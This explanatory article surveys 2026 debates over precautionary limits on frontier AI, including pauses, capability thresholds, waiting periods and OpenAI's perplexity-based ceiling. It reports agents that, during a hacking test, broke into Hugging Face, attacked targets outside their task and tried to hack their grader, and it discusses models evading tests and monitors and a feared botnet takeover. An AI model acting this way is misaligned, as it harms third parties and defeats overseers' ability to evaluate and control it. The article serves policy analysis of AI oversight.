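# Precautionary limits on frontier AI and the disagreement among developers and governments

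## What precautionary limits are and how the disagreement arose

A precautionary limit on artificial intelligence (AI) is a restriction that a company or government places on a model's training, internal use or release before anyone has proved that the model does harm. An open dispute over such limits arose in the United States in late 2026. The heads of several leading AI companies asked for some form of limit on their own technology, and President Donald Trump's administration declined to impose one. The companies also disagreed among themselves about what to limit, how to measure it and who should enforce it.

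Frontier developers are companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day. The main ones are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude), Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, which some reports call SpaceXAI.

A limit can apply to a model's training, internal use or release. In training, the developer builds the model's abilities by pretraining it on a very large body of data and then shaping its behaviour in further rounds. During internal use, which follows or overlaps with training, staff test the model and use it for work inside the company. At release, customers get access to it. The public mostly notices release, but much of the present argument concerns internal use, because developers now use their newest models to help build the next ones. If each generation of models builds a more capable generation, which then does the same, the result is recursive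 self-improvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that this had begun across the industry and was the main reason AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer.

### Kinds of limit

In a unilateral pause, one company halts or delays its work without any promise from its rivals. The pause can apply to any stage of development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) that the company had paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. Anthropic's pause covers only training. According to *AI*, an issue of Parekh's technology newsletter (2026), the company has moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Only the company itself enforces such a pause,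 and it can end the pause at any time.

A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as a certain skill at breaking into computer systems, at which a model must have specified safeguards. Both the level and the safeguards are set in advance. Depending on how the rule is written, a developer may not train the model further, use it internally or release it until the safeguards are in place. Developers already include thresholds in their safety frameworks, the policies that they publish and apply to themselves. OpenAI would like all the leading companies to adopt the same thresholds. Amodei would put them into law. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, public agencies or licensed third parties would enforce his thresholds and could block a model's training or deployment.

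A waiting period is a narrower limit that prohibits a developer from using a new model to develop the next one until a fixed time has passed. It does not by itself bar release. Anthropic has adopted a voluntary 14-day wait for its own models, which Parekh, citing Reuters, contrasts with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require of all developers.

A ceiling on capability is the least familiar of these devices. Altman and Brockman proposed limiting how far superintelligence, AI that exceeds human intelligence, may surpass people. Since a model acquires most of its ability in training, a ceiling is in effect a limit on what a company may train. A developer passes a threshold by showing that its safeguards are good enough, but a ceiling would apply even to a model whose aims match human intentions perfectly. The reason given is that people may be unable to control something they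 cannot understand. In practice the two may be hard to tell apart, because OpenAI would let the ceiling rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve, which would make it much like a series of thresholds. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes a plan for the developers to agree on the limits among themselves. Diario TI points out that Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit would lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

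A ban prohibits a kind of AI at every stage, and the state enforces it. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, have announced a bill that would do this. It has two parts, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’*: a permanent prohibition on developing or deploying superintelligent AI, and a temporary pause on advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules. Sanders defines superintelligence as AI that is smarter than any human and can operate independently beyond human control. The permanent prohibition therefore resembles a ceiling that never rises, and it raises the same practical difficulty, since a regulator would need a test for when a model has come too close to superintelligence. Bans can also be much narrower. Amodei has suggested that the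 easiest international agreement to reach would forbid only a few plainly dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons, according to the Associated Press report *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026).

"Pacing" AI, a term used throughout the debate, means slowing the growth of its capability so that safety work keeps up, without stopping development. Pacing is more an aim than a method, and thresholds, waiting periods and pauses are all possible ways to achieve it. Amodei and Altman both say they want pacing but not a general halt.

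Self-governance means rules that companies set and enforce for themselves, singly or as a group; public regulation means rules that a legislature or agency sets by law and the state enforces. An agreement can still be self-governance when officials take part. Six companies and the president signed an accord on AI safety at the White House in September 2026, but it is self-governance: Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document is not a law and does not establish a common auditor appointed by the government. Public regulation can also leave much of the work to private parties, as it would with Amodei's licensed testers.

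### From the 2023 letter to December 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, made the first prominent demand for a precautionary limit on frontier AI. In an open letter, it asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Musk signed, and announced xAI a few months later. No leading laboratory stopped. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense at the time, because the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so researchers would have learned little about those dangers by studying them during the extra months. He thinks this objection no longer applies to the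 models of 2026.

Governments instead sought voluntary commitments from companies. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, promised the Biden White House that people inside and outside their companies would test their models before release. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Most thresholds now in use come from that agreement or from the few company policies that preceded it. Later summits relied even less on obligations. The declaration from the first summit, held at Bletchley in Britain in 2023, had 28 signatories and dealt heavily with safety, while the 2026 New Delhi declaration emphasized "industry-led voluntary measures", a framing that the trade outlet MeriTalk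 found close to the Trump administration's own.

A security breach changed the tone of the debate. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large number of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by operating software. Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had likely carried it out. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation on 26 August. Amodei, who cites that investigation, describes a swarm of agents that acted as a fanatically devoted collective, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack into the "grader" that evaluated their performance.

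Nobody was hurt, and Amodei calls the economic damage minimal. But he noted that the agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, and he warned that a more capable group with the same disposition could have done catastrophic damage. He worried, without claiming to have measured the risk, that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Amodei runs a competitor of the company concerned, but he also wrote that similar, less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier developer should act as if this one had been its own. A rule that applied only to release would not have covered the incident, because the agents did their damage during an internal test with no customer involved.

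In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who said he had worked on pretraining at both OpenAI and Anthropic, publicly resigned. According to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026), he accused both companies of pursuing more advanced systems irresponsibly, and his resignation carried the argument beyond specialists. In his essay, published on 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees. He also called for coordination, first among companies in democratic countries and then among governments. Within days, Altman and Musk backed the call to slow down. Altman wrote on X that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be".

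Trump rejected an AI slowdown days after CEOs called for one, telling reporters at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). On 14 September he wrote on Truth Social that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, counted this as his third rejection of new safety rules in three days.

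Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement on internal controls and outside audits. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories' companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, which makes the chips that most developers train on. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended but did not sign. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

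The accord's name can mislead because "superintelligence" is used in two senses. On the same day as the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, Business Standard reported. White House documents have since used the phrase for AI in general, while Altman, Sanders and Casar use it for systems that surpass people.

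In November, Democrats won sweeping victories in the midterm elections. These victories and public concern made safety legislation more likely, according to *‘Beyond our control’*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times. Anthropic went public in the middle of the month. On 30 November, exactly four years after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Anthropic and OpenAI made new proposals within hours of each other. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined five principles for a federal law and announced the delay to Anthropic's next model. Altman and Brockman followed with their proposal for a ceiling and shared thresholds.

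The administration kept to the accord, and on 3 December members of its AI task force met representatives of all six signatories to set dates for carrying it out. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), a Reuters report, states that, according to the White House, the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. None of these steps requires a company to slow down.

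### A reversal, with exceptions

In earlier disputes, officials usually asked for rules and many companies resisted them. The clearest American case was California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and be able to shut a model down. The legislature passed it despite opposition from OpenAI, Google and Meta, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. By the autumn of 2026, Amodei was asking Congress to give the government power to halt a model's development, and Altman was saying he would welcome a federal framework of safety standards. The White House was telling them it already had all the power it needed.

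The reversal came more from a change in the government's position than from a change in the companies'. Altman told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that a federal agency should license the most capable models, and Amodei testified to the Senate in favour of regulation that July. Musk supported California's SB 1047. The biggest change was in the presidency, when Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI within hours of taking office in January 2025. Companies also find it easier to favour regulation in general than to accept a particular bill, as the fight over SB 1047 showed, and the developers now asking for limits have not yet agreed on a text.

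The companies calling for limits do not speak for the whole industry. Huamani and Chan quote Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, objecting that a few powerful laboratories in one country would be setting the limits for everybody. He objects more to who sets the limits than to having them. Coxon complained instead that companies calling for caution were themselves reckless. The companies that do want limits also disagree about the state's role. Anthropic asks for a law, while OpenAI's November statement relies on an agreement among developers.

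The American government is at least as divided. MeriTalk reports Trump's posts alongside the views of several legislators. Sanders called the executives' agreement a start and wanted a ban. Senator Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, asked for an immediate hearing with the leading companies. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the committee that would hold it, has said that AI should have rules and guardrails but that slowing it down is an "impossible endeavor". The federal government and the states also disagree. National Law Review's *White House Issues Executive Order Seeking a National AI Policy Framework* (2025) summarises an executive order of 11 December 2025 in which Trump sought a single, minimally burdensome national standard in place of state AI laws and told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court. Congress has not settled that conflict,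 so developers that want binding limits, or want to avoid them, still have to lobby more than one government.

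## What Anthropic and OpenAI propose, and where they differ

Anthropic and OpenAI published their current proposals on the same day. Anthropic's came after Amodei had spent months asking for broader government powers. In June he wanted the government to be able to keep a dangerous model off the market, and by the end of November he also wanted it to be able to stop a company from training one. OpenAI's proposal builds on a measure of model ability that its chief scientist had put forward eight days earlier.

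### Amodei's proposals from June to November

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to aircraft and called for a regime like that of the Federal Aviation Administration, the American agency that certifies aircraft. The plan did not yet include slowing down. Anthropic had previously asked mostly for transparency laws, under which developers publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei said that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have produced useless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He thought that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that exposed serious risks to cybersecurity, had ended that uncertainty.

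Under the June plan, outside testers would examine every model above a set amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release, but only on those four grounds and with protections against political favouritism. Amodei added that AI might one day resemble nuclear material for weapons more than aircraft, which would call for harsher rules, but he did not want to go further than the evidence supported.

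Three months later he asked for limits on speed as well. AI had begun to accelerate its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. Amodei set out three steps in September, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Every frontier developer takes in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who have ongoing access like an employee's. They check the training process as well as the finished model.
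2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, China above all, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

The evaluators come first because the other two steps depend on them. A company that slows down wants to know that its rivals have too. Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. NDTV Profit reports that the evaluators could enter offices, use internal systems, read risk assessments and publish their findings, with limited restrictions for confidentiality and security. For the third step, Amodei described four levels of international agreement: a ban on the most dangerous uses, mandatory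 safety assessments, limits on AI's ability to improve itself, and wider restrictions on the pace of development.

Amodei believed that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to work on alignment, which means making a model's aims match what people intend. He said developers should also use the time to fix weaknesses in their monitoring and in the sealed environments where they test models, learn more about what happens inside a model, and design tests that a capable model cannot easily evade.

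In September, he preferred a series of checkpoints, capability thresholds tied to evidence of particular safety properties. As alternatives, he considered capping the computers used for training and limiting the use of AI to improve AI, but he thought companies could get around these more easily than around an assessment of how a model behaves. Because laws take time, he wanted the companies to set standards among themselves in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

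Amodei does not want a pause, and in November he gave three reasons: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. (He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.) The worry about authoritarian states counts against an American pause that China does not join, but it has little force against a verified pause that includes China. The other two reasons would count against any pause. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter thezvi, therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party took part. He also complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that safe development is possible. That complaint seems fair, since the case for pacing development rather than stopping it depends more on that belief than on anything about China.

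### The five principles for a law

Amodei's outline for federal legislation of 30 November would apply to companies that develop models at or near the frontier. It has five parts, which appear in Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026):

1. Developers assess a model's risks when they start to train it and when they start to use it internally, as well as before its release. They disclose serious incidents, and share the sensitive details with evaluators or regulators.
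2. A government agency, or private organisations that it licenses, tests the model for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. If the risk to the public is unacceptable, the government can block release, internal use or further training.
3. Developers admit embedded evaluators with roughly an employee's access.
4. After training a model with significantly greater capabilities, a developer waits about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. The responsible agency can extend the wait.
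5. Models at a given capability threshold have to meet safety and security standards for that threshold. If a model falls short, the authorities can stop its training or deployment.

The second and fifth parts both include the power to stop a model, but it seems to work differently in each. The government can block a model after testing only if someone finds that it presents an unacceptable risk, but it can enforce a threshold whenever the developer has not put the required safeguards in place. Enforcing a threshold would matter most if tests cannot reliably find the danger, for example because the model behaves well whenever it detects a test.

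The biggest change since June is that the law would now cover work inside the company, where the Hugging Face attack began. A government could more easily abuse power over internal work than power over releases, because the public cannot see what the authorities are judging. Amodei therefore wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. He would let states adopt stricter rules in most areas and leave existing liability law in place.

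An outline of principles leaves much of the difficult work to whoever drafts the law. Mowshowitz supports compulsory risk assessments but does not know how to specify one that developers could not game. He has a similar worry about testing. The leading companies already test their models before release, so a duty to test adds little unless a bad result has consequences. Much would therefore depend on how the law defined an unacceptable risk and where it set the thresholds.

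### What a waiting period would do

The waiting period is the newest part of Amodei's plan and the easiest to put into numbers. It is meant to keep a new model from immediately working on its successor, because that would leave human researchers less and less time to learn what each model is like. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, gives some evidence that models are already speeding up the work. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Amodei says that models cannot yet build their successors without human intervention but may be able to soon.

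Anthropic's own 14-day wait begins when training ends. It covers only models that advance the frontier (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If the company judges a model safe for internal use, the company can use it for security and safety research during the wait. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

Suppose a developer needs 120 days to produce each generation of models, so three generations take 360 days. If the developer has to wait before each generation and does no useful work on it during the wait, the total grows by three times the length of the wait.

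| Wait per generation | Three generations, if work stops during the wait | Three generations, if work continues at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 360 days | 360 days |
| 14 days | 402 days | 381 days |
| 60 days | 540 days | 450 days |
| 90 days | 630 days | 495 days |

The middle column shows the most delay the rule could add, which is about 12% for Anthropic's own wait, 50% for 60 days and 75% for 90. The real delay is smaller if staff can start the next model without the last one's help, and they usually can. They can also keep using older models whose wait is over. The last column assumes that staff work half as fast with these as with the newest model, so a 60-day wait delays them by only 30 days. Half speed is an illustrative guess. If staff could work at full speed without the new model, the wait would cause no delay.

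The wait would matter more if development sped up. If AI cut the time needed for each generation from 120 days to 30, three generations would take 90 days without a wait, up to 132 days with a 14-day wait, and up to 360 days with a 90-day wait. The newest models would then be doing most of the research, so work during the wait would also be slower. The best argument for the wait is that it slows development fairly little while people still do much of the work, and most in the situation that Amodei fears. The same arithmetic suggests that a 14-day wait would test the procedure more than it would slow development, and Amodei describes it as a small first step.

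The rule could fail in at least three ways. It sets a minimum time between generations but doesn't limit how much each one improves on the last. It applies only to models with significantly greater capabilities, so a developer might take many small steps, none of which counts as significant. Someone also has to decide which research is for safety and which is for capability, and some research, such as a better method for finding errors in a model's reasoning, may serve both. Amodei said in September that companies could evade limits on using AI to improve AI more easily than tests of behaviour, and this applies to the waiting period too. The rule would probably be of little use without embedded evaluators, who might catch evasion because they could see what staff use a model for.

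### OpenAI's two principles

Altman and Brockman start from a different worry. OpenAI sees AI development as a commercial contest, a contest between nations, and a matter of common interest to all people. The company wants the two contests to continue because it thinks competition drives progress and keeps power from concentrating in one firm. It wants common standards only for superintelligence.

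OpenAI proposes two principles for those standards: the adjustable ceiling on how far superintelligence may surpass people, and a requirement that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The standards would have to suit different technical approaches, leave few openings for misuse and apply consistently across companies, though OpenAI accepts that interpreting them will always take some judgment. OpenAI thinks society should decide how far superintelligence ultimately exceeds human intelligence.

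To pass the first threshold under these standards, a developer would have to show monitorability, meaning that people or tools can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning and actions. OpenAI chose this test because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Today's leading models usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers use monitors, often other AI models, to check it for signs of cheating or sabotage. This method works only as long as the chain of thought reflects what the model is really doing.

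In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki predicted that the main ways of auditing a model's alignment would degrade further, and that models would recognise more often that they are being tested or trained. He wants developers to commit to a common limit and not to cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out, citing Reuters, that he did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

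OpenAI has named the subject of the first test but has not written the test. The subject is a sensible choice because evidence about a model's other safeguards becomes much harder to trust if nobody can tell what the model is doing.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

To place limits on capability, developers need a way to measure it. OpenAI proposes perplexity, used alongside other evaluations, and calls it the closest thing it has to a model's IQ. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it gives a probability to every token that might come next. Perplexity measures how well those probabilities match the text that actually follows:

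perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually occurred. If a model gave the four tokens of a passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their natural logarithms add up to about −4.16. Dividing by 4 and changing the sign gives 1.04, and the exponential of 1.04 is about 2.83. On average, the model was as unsure as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers often leave out the exponential and quote the logarithm, here 1.04, which they call log-perplexity or cross-entropy loss.

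Pachocki published OpenAI's log-perplexity scores, which the company had treated as a commercial secret. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. OpenAI began to get groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics with a model that scored about 0.76. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.7, though he does not know what they will be. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the corresponding perplexities are about 2.7, 2.5, 2.1 and 2.0, so perplexity fell by a little over 0.5 between GPT-3.5 and the model that produced the mathematical results.

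His case for the measure is that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text in pretraining, and that later training mainly draws out existing abilities. A better predictor may therefore have abilities that nobody has thought to test. Ordinary benchmarks also become too easy as models improve, and GPT-4 had largely exhausted the ones used for GPT-2 and GPT-3. Perplexity may also have an advantage over computing power, the trigger in Amodei's June plan. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a METR employee, posting as Tenobrus, who notes that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. A cap on computing power would miss that progress, whereas perplexity should register whatever part of it improves prediction.

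A limit that several companies share needs scores that are comparable between them. Current scores are not, partly because companies use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. In the example above, the model gave the whole passage a probability of 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 1 in 64. Suppose a rival's tokenizer cuts the same passage into two longer tokens, and the rival's model gives each a probability of 1 in 8. The passage again gets 1 in 64, so the two models predicted it equally well, but the rival's perplexity is higher, at 8. Scores within OpenAI's own series may not be comparable either, because the company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published graph does not correct for the change.

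Researchers can avoid the tokenizer problem by averaging over characters instead of tokens. Choosing the text is harder. OpenAI's scores come from its own internal computer code, which other companies cannot see. If OpenAI published the code so rivals could run the same test, it might end up in training data, and models would then score well by remembering it. An independent body could keep a secret collection of text for testing every company's models, but a company that trained heavily on similar material would still have an edge unrelated to general ability. Pachocki admits that comparison is difficult and hopes that more openness will produce a method. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief has also said that companies' scores are not directly comparable.

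Perplexity also does not measure progress made after pretraining. Reasoning at length before answering lets a model solve far harder problems, but does not improve its score for predicting a given text. Mowshowitz reads the published graph as showing little difference between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, because nearly all the progress in between came from reasoning and other later training. If developers had agreed in 2023 only on a limit slightly better than GPT-4's score, it would hardly have restricted that progress. Scores began to improve quickly again only with GPT-5.3. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, although OpenAI acknowledges that it has little text of this kind that its models have not trained on.

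The limit is also hard to set. Some of any text is unpredictable, so no model's score can go below a certain floor, and nobody knows where that floor is. Pachocki expects that as models approach it, smaller improvements in the score will come with larger leaps in intelligence. He also stresses that nobody could have said in advance which abilities would appear at which score. This is a reason to have a limit that does not depend on testing for known dangers, but it also means that any particular number would be partly a guess.

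On this evidence, perplexity is better for tracking one company's pretraining over time than for holding several companies to the same limit. A shared limit would need a common test and separate measures of what models can do when they reason at length. OpenAI's phrase "alongside other evaluations" allows for both.

### The points of difference

Amodei's fifth principle and OpenAI's second are nearly the same, since both would stop a model at a capability threshold until its safeguards are good enough. Both companies also want to avoid recursive self-improvement without any human involvement.

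Amodei and Pachocki differ on how central the automation of AI research is to the problem. Amodei's waiting period is meant to slow automation. Pachocki thinks a focus on full automation misses something crucial, because AI could cause a sudden jump in capability while people are still in charge of the research, just by finding better pretraining methods. He compares this with mathematics, where results came one after another as soon as a model was good enough, and thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research as early as 2027. A waiting period would put time between such jumps but would not make them smaller, whereas a capability limit would apply however the developer had reached it. But a capability limit has no effect until developers agree on how to measure capability and where to set the limit, while they can start a waiting period immediately.

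Pachocki attributes most of OpenAI's acceleration in 2026 to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation, though he says AI has helped design the most recent models. If he is right, and the same holds elsewhere, waiting periods would so far have slowed the industry only a little. METR's finding about Anthropic suggests a larger effect. The two observations come from different companies and measure different things, so both may be true.

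The companies disagree more plainly about law. Amodei writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, because a single company that defects can put the public at risk. OpenAI asks every frontier developer to make the same commitment, and its November statement does not call for a statute. Altman has suggested that discussion of perplexity could help the companies meet their promises under the White House accord. But OpenAI does not rule out a role for governments. Constantin recalls that Altman told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI.

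Anthropic has so far lobbied for less than Amodei's essay proposes. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, agrees with many of the proposals but says the company has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that contained none of them. Amodei has since promised to make a law along the lines of his five principles one of his top priorities, though that promise will be easier to judge when Congress has a bill to consider.

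Anthropic has committed to embedded evaluators, and Altman pledged in September that OpenAI would match that commitment, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. The companies' other voluntary steps reflect their separate concerns. Anthropic is testing a waiting period, and OpenAI is publishing its scores.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
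| What it would limit | Training, internal use and release of models without adequate safeguards; early use of a new model to improve the next | How far superintelligence exceeds people; progress past each threshold without proof of safeguards |
| Measure | Risk assessments and outside tests; capability thresholds; days since the end of training | Perplexity alongside other evaluations; monitorability as the first test |
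| Number named | A wait of about 60 to 90 days by law; 14 days for its own models | None for the first limit; Pachocki expects new capabilities at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.7 |
| Enforcer | Government agencies, with licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Not specified; developers would commit to shared standards |
| Role of law | Central: a federal minimum, with power to block training, internal use and release | The November statement does not call for a statute; Altman would welcome federal standards |
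| Steps already taken | Work with embedded evaluators; trial of the 14-day wait; delay of its next model's pretraining | Pledge to admit embedded evaluators; publication of perplexity scores; September pause in training and evaluation |

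## Where Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Nvidia stand

Google, Microsoft and xAI have supported slower or more closely regulated development in general terms, while Meta and Nvidia opposed a coordinated slowdown in September. At first, support required little action. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*, an opinion piece of 16 September, pointed out that nobody who had endorsed Amodei's essay had named an upcoming model that would be delayed because of it. Anthropic and OpenAI have since held back some of their work, but the other companies' records consist more of statements than of actions.

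### Google

Google's most detailed position comes from Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. TechRadar's *Google DeepMind chief boasts we've 'make sand think'* reports that in July 2026 he called for "urgent action" before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. In September, at a summit in Scotland hosted by King Charles, he said AGI was a few years away. Stan (2026), in *We will not lose control of our destiny*, reports that the summit ended without commitments.

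Hassabis said that the details of Amodei's September essay needed work but its direction was correct. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) describes his own plan for a frontier AI standards body that would develop testing protocols and examine models for dangers to national security. Hassabis thought that the industry would probably have to fund it, because it would need first-rate specialists and a great deal of computing power. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers.

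FINRA is private but backed by law. Nearly all brokers who deal with the public must join, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules. Congress would have to pass a law before an AI body could bind unwilling developers in the same way. The plan would fit fairly easily into Amodei's system of licensed testers, though he also wants a power to stop a company's training, which goes well beyond the plan.

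On 30 November Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for an international pact on human control of AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
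- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham hopes the G20, a group of large economies, will agree to this "Manchester Compact" while Britain holds the presidency in 2027. The leaders' summit is not until that November, and The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that he admitted the world could not wait that long to act.

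Hassabis wrote that human oversight and adaptable safety standards were essential both for managing AI's risks and for realising its potential, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *伯纳姆警告AI或逼近自我进化临界点，划红线称人类必须掌控AI* (2026). *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as looking forward to working with governments "to get this balance right".

The pact is easy for a company to support at this stage because the principle of human control does not specify how fast a developer may go or what it must prove before training a more capable model. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Google's response to those should be more informative.

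Google has also signed the White House accord. Neither of Hassabis's endorsements, as reported, commits the company to delaying a model. Google has its own reasons for caution. NDTV Profit's *Microsoft AI Chief Says China Isn't Excuse To Forego Regulation* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the companies that have disclosed that their agents hacked into other companies' systems.

### Microsoft

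Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and now runs Microsoft's AI division, has been the most direct of these executives about the need for law. In an Axios interview on 30 November he said that "there is no path forward without regulation". He also said that developers who cannot align a model should not build it and should "stop entirely", according to The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026). This resembles Amodei's statement that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely. In both cases the company decides whether it has reached that point, unless a regulator has the power to decide.

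Suleyman had told CNN in September that regulation "shouldn't have to slow us down", and that fear of China was no excuse for neglecting safety at home. Altman, by contrast, accepted that safety work has significant costs and would slow progress. Suleyman's two statements are compatible if he expects most models to meet the rules without much trouble and only a few to prove uncontrollable. In Financial Express' *Microsoft AI chief backs slower development calls after OpenAI’s ‘Hugging Face’ incident*, he compares AI regulation to the ordinary work of the standards bodies behind other trusted products. He also wanted the leading laboratories to coordinate, which would mean telling third parties how capable their models are, according to Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*.

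He emphasizes containment more than Amodei or Altman do. By containment he means enforceable limits on what an AI system can do and how far it can act on its own. "You can't steer something you can't control," he wrote in January 2026. NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control* (2026) reports that he prefers AI built for particular fields, such as medicine, to general systems with open-ended autonomy.

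This emphasis has brought Suleyman into conflict with Anthropic, whose guiding document for Claude describes the model's moral status as deeply uncertain. He argues that an AI that thinks it has rights will be much harder to interrupt or turn off. In September Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which commits its models to accepting human intervention and shutdown. The company indicated that it would give up some capabilities to achieve this, according to TechRadar's *An unreleased AI tackled a 150-year-old math problem*. The code would restrict how Microsoft's models behave, not how quickly the company develops them.

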